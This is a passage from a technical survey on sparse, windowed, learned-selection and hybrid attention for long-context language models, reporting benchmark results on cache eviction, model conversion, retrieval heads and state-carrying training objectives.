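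When a loss is large, it helps to know whether the budget was too small or the selector chose badly. Wang, Razanajato and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Dense Attention is Necessary?*, answer this with a reference selector. At each layer it computes full attention, averages the weights over the heads, keeps the top $k$ tokens and recomputes attention over those alone. It saves no time, but it shows what a given budget allows. These are the scores of Qwen3.5-27B on tasks like RULER's at 128,000 tokens:

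| Selection | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Full attention | 96.5 |
| 256 tokens, chosen for each query | within 0.6 points of full attention |
| 256 tokens, shared by 64 neighbouring queries | 79.4 |
| 2,048 tokens, shared by 64 neighbouring queries | 96.6 |

A budget of 256 tokens, about 0.2% of the text, was enough as long as the tokens were selected separately for each query. Sharing one selection among neighbouring queries, as fast software often does, lowered the score by 17 points, and a larger budget restored it. A tester can then replace the reference selector with the real one, and then with the fast software, recording the loss at each step. The reference isn't a strict upper limit, since the tokens with the most attention aren't always the ones a task needs.

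### Compressing the cache during long reasoning

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, so most of their cache holds their own text. In *Random Attention*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested cache eviction on four such models with problems in mathematics, science and programming. In most tests, the cache could hold about a quarter of a typical chain. They compared methods that score each token's importance with one that keeps the prompt and evicts other tokens at random, separately in each head.

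The table gives the percentage of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500 that were solved with 1,024 cache entries per head. "Unprotected" means that the cache reserved no space for the prompt.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, unprotected | Qwen3-4B, prompt kept | Phi-4-reasoning, unprotected | Phi-4-reasoning, prompt kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SnapKV | 70.3 | 82.9 | 84.4 | 88.9 |
| R-KV | 81.0 | 81.2 | 90.9 | 90.2 |
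| VaSE | 80.9 | 81.2 | 85.3 | 89.5 |
| Most recent tokens | 24.6 | 84.3 | 66.5 | 88.4 |
| Random | 45.9 | 87.4 | 75.9 | 91.0 |
| Full cache | 93.9 | 93.9 | 92.2 | 92.2 |

These prompts average only about 90 tokens, but protecting them from eviction raised the score of a plain recency window from 24.6% to 84.3% on Qwen3-4B. Once every method kept the prompt, none of the three scoring methods did better than random eviction. Comparisons of eviction methods should therefore treat the prompt the same way for every method and include random eviction as a baseline.

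Random eviction works this well because the model's chain of thought restates the intermediate results it is still using, and because each head keeps a different sample of the text. In a test with planted facts, a model almost never retrieved a fact that survived in only one head, but almost always retrieved one that survived in several. A fact that appears only once is still at risk, and a good scoring method could help preserve it. Random eviction is also weaker on long prompts. In the programming tasks, where the longest prompts took up half the budget, a scoring method called TriAttention beat it by about three points on Qwen3-32B.

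Compression also lowered scores. With random eviction and a protected prompt, Qwen3-4B lost 6.5 points on MATH500 and 6.3 on programming, while Phi-4-reasoning lost 1.2 and 3.0.

An earlier study, *Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025), ranked eviction methods differently. It tested five of them on eight reasoning tasks, with only 128 to 512 cache entries. A variant of SnapKV that re-scores the tokens as the model writes did best on the reasoning models, sometimes better than the full cache. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it solved 72% of a set of school mathematics problems at both 128 and 512 entries, compared with 70% for the full cache. Getting the same score with four times the budget is a reason to check how many entries the cache actually held. The full-cache baseline was also weak, at only 46% of the MATH500 problems with the same model, half the rate of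 the models in *Random Attention*.

*Hold Onto That Thought* also found that small caches can make a model write longer chains of thought. A method that halves the time per token saves no time if the model then generates twice as many tokens, so tests should record answer length and total time as well as accuracy.

Whether clever scoring helps is still unsettled. *AvoKV-E* (2026) describes a score that accounts for the content of the values and delays eviction until a token has had a chance to be useful. It matched or beat three other kinds of scoring method on two reasoning models, with the largest gains at the tightest budgets. A comparison with random eviction and a protected prompt would show how much of the gain comes from the score.

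### How a test can mislead

Perplexity is calculated from the average loss over all the tokens of a text, and most tokens are easy to predict from the words just before them. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on something far back, and restricting attention lowers the model's probability for those tokens from 37% to 2%. The average loss per token rises by about 0.03, which raises a perplexity of 10 to 10.3. Few people would worry about such a small increase, even though the model has nearly lost the ability to use distant text.

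Early long-context models showed the same effect. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) compared three of them with Llama 2, which could handle only 4,096 tokens, and found that Llama 2's perplexity was about as good. *Giraffe* (2023) reported that perplexity rose sharply when a text was longer than a model could process at all, but that at lengths the model could process, perplexity was less sensitive than a retrieval task when the model used its context less. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes a remedy called LongPPL, which computes perplexity only over tokens that depend on the long context and does track performance on long-context tasks.

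A mean over tasks can be just as insensitive. According to *Jamba-1.5* (2024), eight of RULER's 13 tasks are forms of needle retrieval, two are aggregation, two are question answering and one is variable tracking. If a model completely lost the ability to trace variables, its mean score would fall by at most 7.7 points. In *Coarse Semantic Blocks*, when each query could select only 1/32 of a 512,000-token text, the mean over the 13 tasks fell from 91.5 to 87.7. Eight tasks changed by a point or less, but one multi-key task fell from 99.0 to 76.7.

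Tasks that every model has mastered are the least informative. Single-needle retrieval stayed at or near 100% in that same test, so a tester who used only that task would have called the method lossless. In Nawrot and colleagues' results, large models seem to tolerate sparsity well on tasks that models of all sizes can do, and only the multi-step and whole-text tasks show the opposite. The AI company MiniMax ran into a similar problem when it compared architectures.

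A model may also answer from what it learned in training rather than from the text. Hsieh and colleagues noticed that several models did this more as the text grew longer. Asking the same questions without the text shows how much of a model's score doesn't depend on attending to it.

### Accepted and usable context

Developers advertise the longest input a model accepts, but Hsieh and colleagues defined an "effective" length as the longest at which a model's average score on RULER stays above Llama-2-7B's score at 4,000 tokens. They tested 17 models, all advertised as accepting at least 32,000 tokens. Only about half beat that score at 32,000, even though nearly all were almost perfect at finding a single needle.

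Those models are from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones stay accurate over much longer contexts, but their accuracy still falls as the context grows. The Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters natively handles 256,000 tokens, and an adjustment to its position encoding extends this to a million. With full attention, its accuracy on the hardest multi-key task was 96% at 512,000 tokens and 40% at a million. On a test with eight needles, its score fell from 0.80 at 128,000 tokens to 0.41 at 512,000.

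Since full attention itself gets worse with length, a small loss from restricting it may mean very little. Jo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Sparse Attention*, measured these RULER scores:

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full attention | 95.8 | 84.9 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sparse | 96.1 | 84.8 | 73.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, full attention | 95.2 | 64.9 | 19.7 |
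| Mistral-Nemo-12B, sparse | 95.1 | 63.7 | 19.4 |

Their method lowered Mistral-Nemo's score by only about a quarter of a point at 128,000 tokens. But the model was already failing most of the items, so this result can't show that the method preserves long-range abilities. The Llama result at the same length is better evidence, because Llama still scored 74 with full attention.

A tester can avoid the problem by setting a minimum score and reporting the longest text on which each version reaches it. On the five harder RULER tasks, the Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters reaches a minimum of 80 on texts of up to 512,000 tokens, with either full or sparse attention. If the minimum is 60, the limit rises to a million tokens with full attention but stays at 512,000 with sparse attention.

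A test's stated length also needs checking. At a nominal million tokens, one of RULER's retrieval tasks has only enough material for about 647,000. One of its question-answering tasks reaches the stated length by repeating the paragraph with the answer about five times, which makes a longer text easier in one respect. Jamba-1.5's developers couldn't reproduce the good RULER scores published for Gemini Pro, and its outputs showed that it often refused or failed to answer. Without reading those outputs, one could mistake the low score for a failure to remember the text.

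Usable length also depends on the task. A model that can find a sentence in a million-token text may still lose track of changing values in a much shorter one, as commercial models did on StateBench.

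## Converting a trained model or training it with restricted attention

Most tests of long-context language models restrict a trained model's attention without training it further. A developer who can afford more training can instead convert the model, which means switching it to restricted attention and then continuing to train it. The developer can also train a new model with restricted attention from the start, or keep full attention in some layers and restrict the rest. Training can remove mismatch loss but not capability loss, so it helps to know the size of each before paying for training.

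### Measuring mismatch and capability loss

The test needs two models trained on the same data, one with full attention and one with restricted attention. Running each model with both kinds of attention gives four scores. Shen and colleagues ran this test on models of about a billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Their restricted model used MoBA, a sparse method that ranks blocks of tokens by their average key, and each token could attend to at most 256 tokens. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

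| | Run with full attention | Run with sparse attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with full attention | 15.13 | 17.05 |
| Trained with sparse attention | 16.68 | 16.54 |

Sparse attention raises the perplexity of the model trained with full attention by 1.92. Training with sparse attention removes 0.51 of this increase, which is the mismatch loss. The remaining 1.41, almost three quarters of the increase, is capability loss.

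With a budget of 1,024 tokens, the ranking reverses. When both models run with sparse attention, the one trained with full attention reaches 15.67 and the one trained with sparse attention reaches 16.02. Both can attend to the same number of tokens, so the budget can't explain the difference. The model trained with sparse attention seems to have learned less from the same data.

Shen and colleagues attribute this to missing gradients. A gradient is the correction that training computes for each part of the network from the error in a prediction. With full attention, every earlier key affects the output and so receives a correction. With sparse attention, a dropped key receives none from that query, even if it should have been kept. Dropped keys also take no part in the softmax. In full attention, raising one key's weight lowers all the others, which teaches the model to give irrelevant keys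 low scores. Sparse training gives the model less practice at this, which would explain why the MoBA model gets slightly worse when it can attend to everything. In a needle test on 8,000-token texts, the MoBA model succeeded in only 32% of trials when run with full attention, while the model trained with full attention always succeeded.

SSA uses full attention in a random half of the training steps and sparse attention in the rest, and penalises differences between the full and sparse attention outputs in each layer. With a budget of 256 tokens, it reached a perplexity of 15.96. At least 0.58 of the 1.41 points therefore came from the way MoBA trains and not from the 256-token limit. Any measured capability loss depends on the training method, and a better method may reduce it.

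Perplexity is again a poor indicator of long-range abilities. After further training on texts of 32,000 tokens, SSA with a budget of 1,024 found a needle in 17% of 16,000-token texts, while full attention found it in 99%.

### Retrieval heads

Much of the ability a model loses when its attention is limited to a window depends on a small share of its attention heads. These retrieval heads give a lot of weight to distant text related to the current token. For example, if a contract introduces "Ms Alvarez" on its first page and page 90 contains another "Ms", a retrieval head can attend to the earlier passage and bring back the name. If the name appears nowhere nearer, the head needs those distant tokens, or a copy of their content in a later token's vector. Most other heads attend mainly to nearby text and lose little from a window, as long as it keeps the attention sinks.

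Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, find retrieval heads by inserting the same short passage at the beginning and end of a long document. If $A$ is the set of positions in the first copy and $B$ the set in the second, the score of head $h$ is

$$R_h=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t\in B}\sum_{i\in A}a^{(h)}_{ti}$$

Each head's score is the average share of attention that tokens in the second copy of the text give to the first copy. Zhou and colleagues report that the scores hardly depend on the text, so one long document is enough to compute them. They treat the top 15% of heads as retrieval heads.

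The number of tokens a retrieval head needs varies widely. In one long passage, the word "Galápagos" made a head spread its attention so broadly that it took about 8,000 tokens to cover 90% of it. For a question about information planted in the text, two tokens covered 96.6%. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep as many tokens as it takes to reach an estimated 90% of the attention, instead of a fixed number.

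Testing with a repeated passage finds heads that match identical text, but it could miss a head that links a question to an answer worded differently.

### How MiniMax returned to full attention

MiniMax has tried most of these options in turn. Its 2025 model MiniMax-Text-01 was a hybrid of linear-attention and full-attention layers. Sun's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* gives the account of the company's pre-training lead. On the standard benchmarks of the time, which covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and long documents, the hybrid looked as good as full attention. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which each step depends on the result of an earlier one. The team designed substitute tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention again, but didn't know whether those tests would still predict real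 performance in a larger model.

For a later model, M2, they tried to convert a full-attention model into a mixture of window and full attention. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report, they continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens in various configurations. They changed the proportion of window attention, adjusted the position encoding, mixed the two types within layers as well as between them, and added sink tokens. Every version did worse on retrieval, multi-hop reasoning and learning from examples in the prompt. The report compares one version with the full-attention baseline:

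| Test | Full attention | With windows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER several needles, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER several needles, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translation into English using material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
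| Translation from English using material in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |

A team that tested only general knowledge, mathematics and 32,000-token texts would have found no loss at all.

The results after fine-tuning are less clear. Full attention did better on five of seven agent benchmarks, including a customer-service test for telecoms (32.5 against 21.0), but the window version did better on a similar test for retail (67.5 against 62.3). Some of these differences are tiny, such as full attention's 1.9-point lead on GAIA-103, which amounts to two of 103 questions. The losses at 128,000 tokens are stronger evidence than the agent scores.

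MiniMax released M2 with full attention in all 62 layers. Sun attributes the failed conversion to retrieval heads, which form early in pre-training and which later training can hardly change. If a conversion restricts such a head to a window, the model doesn't develop a replacement. A developer could identify these heads and keep full attention in them, but Sun thinks it nearly impossible to find them all. Zhou and colleagues are more optimistic, but their published RULER table stops at 64,000 tokens, and MiniMax's largest losses on RULER appeared at 128,000.

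### Training a model to select tokens

M2's successor, M3, uses sparse attention, but not windows. Each layer can still reach any earlier token, and the model learns which ones to select. DeepSeek had introduced a similar design, DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), with its V3.2 model in 2025. DSA adds a small component called an indexer to the attention layer. As Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe it, the layer handles each new token in three steps:

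1. The indexer compares the new token with every earlier token. It uses several small heads and a function that sets negative values to zero, and it gives each earlier token its own score.
2. The layer keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens. All its attention heads share this selection.
3. The heads compute exact attention over the selected tokens.

The error in next-token prediction can't be used to train the indexer, because each token is either selected or not, and a slight change in a score usually leaves the selection unchanged. Developers instead train the indexer to imitate full attention. *LatentIndex* (2026) gives a typical recipe, applied to the small model DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In the first stage, the model runs with full attention and its original weights stay frozen, while the indexers learn to reproduce the attention weights, averaged over heads. In the second stage,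 the layers attend only to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. The whole model now trains on next-token prediction, and the indexers keep learning from the attention weights on the selected tokens.

M3's version selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens, or 2,048 tokens in all, and makes a separate selection for each group of heads that shares keys and values. It ranks blocks by their highest-scoring token, so a low average score doesn't exclude a block that contains one highly relevant token.

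Lai and colleagues also found that training can go wrong if the indexer selects tokens from the start. A new model's attention changes quickly in the first few hundred steps, and an untrained indexer selects almost at random. They therefore begin with a short period of full attention. They also stop the indexer's training signal from reaching the rest of the network. Otherwise the model's attention can become simpler, and so easier for the indexer to imitate, which lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks.

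#### The cost of the indexer

Selecting a fixed number of tokens doesn't make the total cost linear, because the indexer still scores every earlier token. In a text of $N$ tokens, full attention takes $2H_q d_h N^2$ operations, where $H_q$ is the number of query heads and $d_h$ the number of entries per head. Lai and colleagues put the cost of their method at

$$H_{kv}\,d_{\text{idx}}N^2+4H_q d_h N\cdot 2048$$

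The first term is the indexer, with one small query for each of $H_{kv}$ groups and $d_{\text{idx}}$ entries per query. The other is the exact attention. Their test model has 64 query heads, 4 groups and 128 entries per head. If the indexer's vectors also have 128 entries, which reproduces their published figure for a million tokens, the savings are:

| Text length | Reduction in attention's arithmetic | Indexer's share of what remains |
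| --- | --- | --- |
| 32,768 | 6.4-fold | 20% |
| 131,072 | 16-fold | 50% |
| 1,048,576 | 28.4-fold | 89% |

The reduction can't exceed 32-fold, however long the text is. The measured gains at a million tokens are smaller (14.2-fold for reading a prompt and 7.6-fold for generating text) because finding and gathering the blocks also takes time.

#### The comparison behind M3

Lai and colleagues compared three models with 109 billion parameters, each trained on 3 trillion tokens in total. The first used full attention throughout. The second used sparse attention after a warmup of 40 billion tokens. The team trained the third with full attention for 2.6 trillion tokens, then converted it to sparse attention and trained it for the remaining 400 billion.

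| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 8,000 tokens | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| VisualWebBench (web pages as images) | 55.6 | 68.4 | 59.4 |

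The sparse model is at least as good as full attention on most of these tests, and the converted model is slightly worse on several. But the sparse model's lead of almost 13 points on VisualWebBench is hard to attribute to sparse attention. If two training runs can differ that much for other reasons, gaps of two or three points on other tests are weak evidence of a difference between the methods. Only one model of each kind was trained, because training several of this size would be very expensive.

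After another 140 billion tokens of training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 72.0 for full attention. The converted model was 2.2 points better at finding several needles, but 1.4 points worse at counting words and 1 point worse at tracing variables. It was also 2.1 points worse at searching and ranking passages in the HELMET benchmark. These losses are much smaller than those from the window conversion, although the two experiments used different models. Lai and colleagues also ran a smaller pilot, in which a window plus the first block of the text had higher perplexity on agent tasks throughout training than learned selection with the same budget.

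The released M3 has 428 billion parameters, while the models in the comparison had 109 billion. MiniMax's first hybrid also matched full attention until the company made it larger, so the match at 109 billion doesn't show that the released M3 performs as well as it would with full attention.

#### What changed in DeepSeek-V4

DSA leaves the stored tokens as they are and reads fewer of them. In its 2026 model V4, DeepSeek also changed what the model stores. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes V4 as a mix of two layer types, CSA and HCA, which combine coarser representations of the whole text with precise access to nearby tokens. In the later V4.1-Flash, some layers also reuse the keys, values and selections of earlier layers instead of computing their own.

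If a layer stores old text in compressed form, it can lose a detail even when it selects the right part of the text. Measuring the dropped attention mass won't detect this loss, so tests should include tasks that depend on exact strings from early in the text. If several layers share a selection, one bad choice affects them all, so tests should also compare the outputs of whole groups of layers.

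### How cheap can conversion be?

MiniMax used 400 billion tokens to convert its test model. Other work suggests that far fewer can be enough, but some of the comparisons are misleading.

A converted model should be compared with the original after equal extra training. *HiSA* (2026) includes this control for a method that computes only part of each query-key comparison instead of dropping tokens. Switching a model with 135 million parameters to this method raised its loss from 2.906 to 2.937. After 1.35 billion more tokens of training, the converted model's loss was 2.836, while the original reached 2.838 after the same amount of extra training with full attention. The extra training therefore removed the increase caused by the switch, and it also explains why the converted model's loss fell below 2.906. However, the model was very small and its texts had only 4,000 tokens.

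Zhou and colleagues offer the strongest evidence that a model can be converted with little training. Their method, RTPurbo, gives 85% of heads a window of 8,192 tokens plus four sinks. The retrieval heads keep the whole cache, but each one gets a small indexer that picks tokens while the model generates text. The indexers train first, with the rest of the model frozen. The whole model then learns to reproduce the original's predictions. The paper's title says this happens within a hundred training steps, but the text reports about 600, on documents that average 48,000 tokens. That comes to at least 29 million tokens, which is very little compared with 400 billion.

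The table shows average RULER scores for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. RazorAttention is an earlier method that also preserves retrieval heads, but needs no training.

| Method | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full attention | 89.7 | 86.2 |
| RazorAttention | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| RTPurbo, variable number of tokens | 90.0 | 85.5 |
| RTPurbo, always 4,096 tokens | 84.4 | 70.5 |

RTPurbo nearly matches full attention, but at 64,000 tokens RazorAttention is only 0.4 points behind it. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from leaving the retrieval heads unrestricted. The training mainly allows those heads to be restricted too during generation. On long mathematical reasoning, the converted model solved 26 of 30 problems in each of two competitions, as many as the original.

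The savings are limited because the retrieval heads still use full attention while processing the prompt, which leaves about a sixth of the original arithmetic at a million tokens. That reduction alone would make an attention layer about six times faster at processing the prompt. Zhou and colleagues report that it is 9.4 times faster, so part of the gain presumably comes from faster software.

Training only the added parts may not be enough. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) uses learned summaries of older text to choose tokens. Its full version averaged 83.3 on RULER at 131,000 tokens, while versions that kept the original network frozen scored 67.7 at best. The training signal also mattered. At 524,000 tokens, a frozen version trained to imitate attention scored 45.3, while one trained on next-token prediction scored 8.9. In MiniMax's pilot experiments, an indexer trained only on next-token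 prediction also did poorly at long-range retrieval.

In *Latent Sparse Attention*, Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues (2026) reduce the indexer's own computation. They group keys into clusters, and the clusters into larger clusters, so the indexer can rule out whole groups without scoring every key. They applied this method to GLM-5.3-Flash, which already used DSA. At 10 million tokens, an attention layer ran 22.7 times faster than before when processing the prompt and 4.6 times faster when generating text, with similar accuracy on a variety of tasks. In the worst case, the search could miss important keys, but real keys may cluster well enough that this rarely happens.

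#### Linear attention is harder to retrofit

Converting a model to linear attention is more ambitious, because it replaces the whole cache with a fixed-size memory. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) compared a dozen such conversions with a much simpler alternative, the original model with a sliding window and four sinks, without any training. Most earlier studies had used a window without sinks as their baseline, which fails badly.

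On six short benchmarks, models limited to a 64-token attention window kept 99.0% of the original models' average score. The best conversion to linear attention kept 99.1%, and most kept less. The QwQ-32B row repeats the original model's scores exactly on all six tests, so it is probably a mistake, but leaving it out would barely change the average. Because models can score this well while attending to only 64 tokens per layer, these benchmarks can't show whether a conversion preserves long-range abilities.

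The differences are much larger when the model has to write out solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K):

| Original model | Full attention | 64-token window | 512-token window | Best converted model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.6 | 0.0 | 41.7 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 75.1 | 0.0 | 52.8 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.8 | 2.7 | 49.2 | 0.6 |

The 512-token window scores higher than the converted models here, but far below full attention on the two Qwen models. In needle tests on texts of 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B with a 128-token window succeeded in 9% to 17% of trials, and a conversion called LoLCATs succeeded in 0% to 4%. Both results are too poor for practical use. The study is a good reason to avoid low-compute conversions to linear attention, but it doesn't show that a window is an adequate replacement for full attention. It also doesn't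 cover models that keep some full-attention layers.

### Hybrids

A hybrid can use recurrent layers to carry a running state and full-attention layers to look up exact details. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, introduced such a design, Kimi Linear, in 2025. Its recurrent layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which keeps a fixed-size memory. According to Tan and colleagues, the company's current model, Kimi K3, has three KDA layers for every full-attention layer, and the full-attention layers store keys and values in compressed form. Only a quarter of the layers have a cache that grows with the text, so a long text needs about a quarter of the cache it would need with full attention in every layer. Qwen3.8-27B has the same proportions, but its recurrent layers use Gated DeltaNet, which tracked changing values better than transformers did on StateBench.

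It is unclear how much full attention a hybrid needs. *HySparse2* (2026) keeps a few full-attention layers because its developers believe they matter for quality. The sparse layers after them choose tokens using these layers' exact attention scores instead of a separate indexer. But in the hybrid described in the *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), raising the share of full-attention layers to half improved reasoning but lowered the RULER average to 78.7. Shen and colleagues' model trained with more selective attention did better on texts longer than those it had trained on, which suggests one possible reason for the drop.

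Contrary to MiniMax, the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says that a mixture of window and full-attention layers matches or beats full attention in every layer, provided each head has a learned sink. This is an extra term in the softmax denominator that lets a head give little weight to all tokens. Sun, however, says that MiniMax's problem had nothing to do with sinks. MiMo and MiniMax could both be right if it matters when windows are introduced. MiniMax put windows on a model whose retrieval heads had already formed, while a model trained with windows from the start could develop those heads in its full-attention layers. Training the same hybrid both ways, on the same data, would test this.

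### Choosing an approach

| Situation | What to try first | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A finished model and no budget for training | Selecting tokens from the whole cache, or full attention in the retrieval heads only | The hardest tasks, at the longest lengths in use |
| A finished model and a modest budget | Learned selection, with the indexer trained first and then the whole model | The original model after equal extra training |
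| A cache that must not grow | A window with sinks | Recall of facts from before the window |
| A new model for long texts | A hybrid, or learned selection after a warmup with full attention | A full-attention model trained on the same data, at more than one size |
| A new model for mostly short texts | Full attention | The cost of the longest texts it will receive |

Developers haven't settled on one answer. Tan and colleagues classified the attention of 58 documented model releases. None of the six from 2022 and 2023 were hybrids, compared with 9 of 25 in the next two years and 17 of 27 in 2026 up to September. They also list eleven of the strongest open-weight models as of September 22, 2026, among them:

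| Model | Attention |
| --- | --- |
| K2-Horizon-375B | Full attention in every layer |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 60 window layers, 10 full-attention layers |
| Kimi K3 | Three KDA layers for each full-attention layer |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 KDA layers, 11 layers with DSA |
| MiniMax-M3 | 3 full-attention layers, 57 layers with learned block selection |
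| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | A mixture of CSA and HCA layers |

All eleven models have some way to look up stored tokens directly, so none relies entirely on a memory of fixed size. The models also differ in size, data and training, so their benchmark scores can't show which type of attention is best.

By late 2026, these designs had made it practical to process texts of a million tokens, but models still used them less reliably than shorter ones. The full version of *Recursive Sparse Attention* scored 94.7 on RULER at 32,000 tokens and 60.5 at a million. In *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention*, a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters stayed close to full attention on five harder RULER tasks up to a million tokens. On a test with eight needles, it stayed close up to 256,000 tokens but fell behind at 512,000. At that length, sparse attention made the model's full-attention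 layers about four times faster at reading the prompt, but the whole model only about 2.3 times faster. The other layers were unchanged and now accounted for about half of the total reading time.

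## Training a model to carry or write down its state

Learned selection and hybrids keep some access to the stored tokens. The alternative is to train the model to work without the history, by carrying what it needs in its vectors or writing it down as text. Testers then have to check both whether the model's predictions depend only on this state and whether the model still works once the history is removed, because a model can pass the first check and fail the second.

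### Two routes to one junction

Suppose two taxis leave the same corner for the same destination. One drives two blocks north and then one block east, while the other drives one block east and then two blocks north. Both reach the same junction, and their past routes don't affect which directions are possible next. A model that predicts from the state should therefore accept the same continuations after either route. If it accepts "west, then south" after one but rejects it after the other, it is relying on a difference between the histories that doesn't matter.

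Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this idea into a test. They trained transformers on journeys through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The map has 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets, and the state is the current junction plus the destination. For each pair of routes to the same state, they looked for a continuation in which the model assigns every step a probability above 1% after one route, but assigns at least one step 1% or less after the other. The pair passed if they found none.

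A companion test uses routes that lead to two different states. Some continuations are legal from only one of the two, and the test measures how many of these the model correctly identifies as such. A third test sometimes replaces the model's chosen turn with a random legal one and checks whether the model still reaches the destination by a valid route.

| Training routes | Top choice is a legal turn | Equal-state pairs passed | Different states told apart | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
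| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 100% | 10% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 100% | 5% | 24% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 74% |

Next-turn legality, the usual measure, doesn't distinguish these models. Many junctions allow the same turns, so a model that fails to distinguish two of them can still output a legal turn, and its mistake shows up only several turns later. Vafa and colleagues give an extreme example, a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows in which play continues until the board is full. A model that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is illegal only once it is full.

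The model trained on random walks could tell different states apart, but it also treated identical states as different in half of the pairs that tested this. The test may slightly understate the model's ability, because the training routes have fewer than 100 directions and the number already used could affect how a route is likely to continue. If so, two routes of different lengths would not quite share a state. Pairing routes of equal length would rule this out.

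A model can pass the equal-state test without having stored the state. It could recompute its position from the whole list of directions at every turn, which would give a perfect score but fail if the first ten directions were deleted.

### Next-Latent Prediction

Ordinary training gives a transformer no reason to merge equivalent histories, since it can look up old tokens when it needs them. Teoh and colleagues supply a reason with a method called Next-Latent Prediction, or NextLat. Alongside the transformer, they train a small network $g$, the dynamics model. It receives the transformer's final-layer vector $h_t$ and the next token $x_{t+1}$, and predicts the next final-layer vector:

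$$\hat h_{t+1}=g(h_t,x_{t+1})$$

The dynamics model never sees the earlier tokens, so it can succeed only if $h_t$ contains everything from them that $h_{t+1}$ will need. The full loss for one step is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{token}}+\lambda_h\,D(\hat h_{t+1},h_{t+1})+\lambda_{\text{KL}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid h_{t+1})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\hat h_{t+1})\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token prediction error. $D$ measures the distance between the predicted and real vectors, and the KL term measures how much the next-token probabilities computed from them differ. Both $D$ and the KL term treat the real vector as a fixed target, because otherwise the transformer could reduce the loss by making its vectors uninformative and therefore easy to predict. Training on these two terms still adjusts $h_t$, so the transformer learns to store what $g$ needs.

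Teoh and colleagues prove that $h_t$ is a sufficient summary of the history if training meets two conditions exactly. The vector $h_t$ must give the right probabilities for the next token, and $g$ must correctly compute $h_{t+1}$ from $h_t$ and that token. The proof works backwards from the end of the text. The second-to-last vector is sufficient because only one token remains to be predicted. If $h_{t+1}$ is sufficient, then so is $h_t$, because $h_t$ gives the right probabilities for the next token and $g$ can then compute $h_{t+1}$, which covers the rest.

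In the earlier example, a text gives a door code, then a page about the weather, then a question asking for the code. With ordinary training, the final vectors on the weather page can omit the code without raising the loss. With NextLat, the vector just before the answer has to contain the code. The vector before it has to predict that vector, so it has to contain the code too, and the same applies to every vector back through the weather page.

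In practice, training meets the two conditions only approximately, and small errors can add up over a long page. A fixed-size vector also can't be sufficient for a text that requires more bits than the vector can store.

Teoh and colleagues tested the method on the random walks through Manhattan. "Effective rank" estimates how many independent directions the model's vectors use. It equals $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values, so vectors that vary equally in 50 directions have an effective rank of 50. For the last column, random legal turns replaced 75% of the model's choices.

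| Training objective | Valid routes | Equal-state pairs passed | Effective rank | Valid routes with detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next token | 97.0% | 65% | 160.1 | 85% |
| Next several tokens, separately | 98.1% | 64% | 57.7 | 95% |
| Next several tokens, jointly | 97.1% | 32% | 215.8 | 87% |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 71% | 52.7 | 95% |

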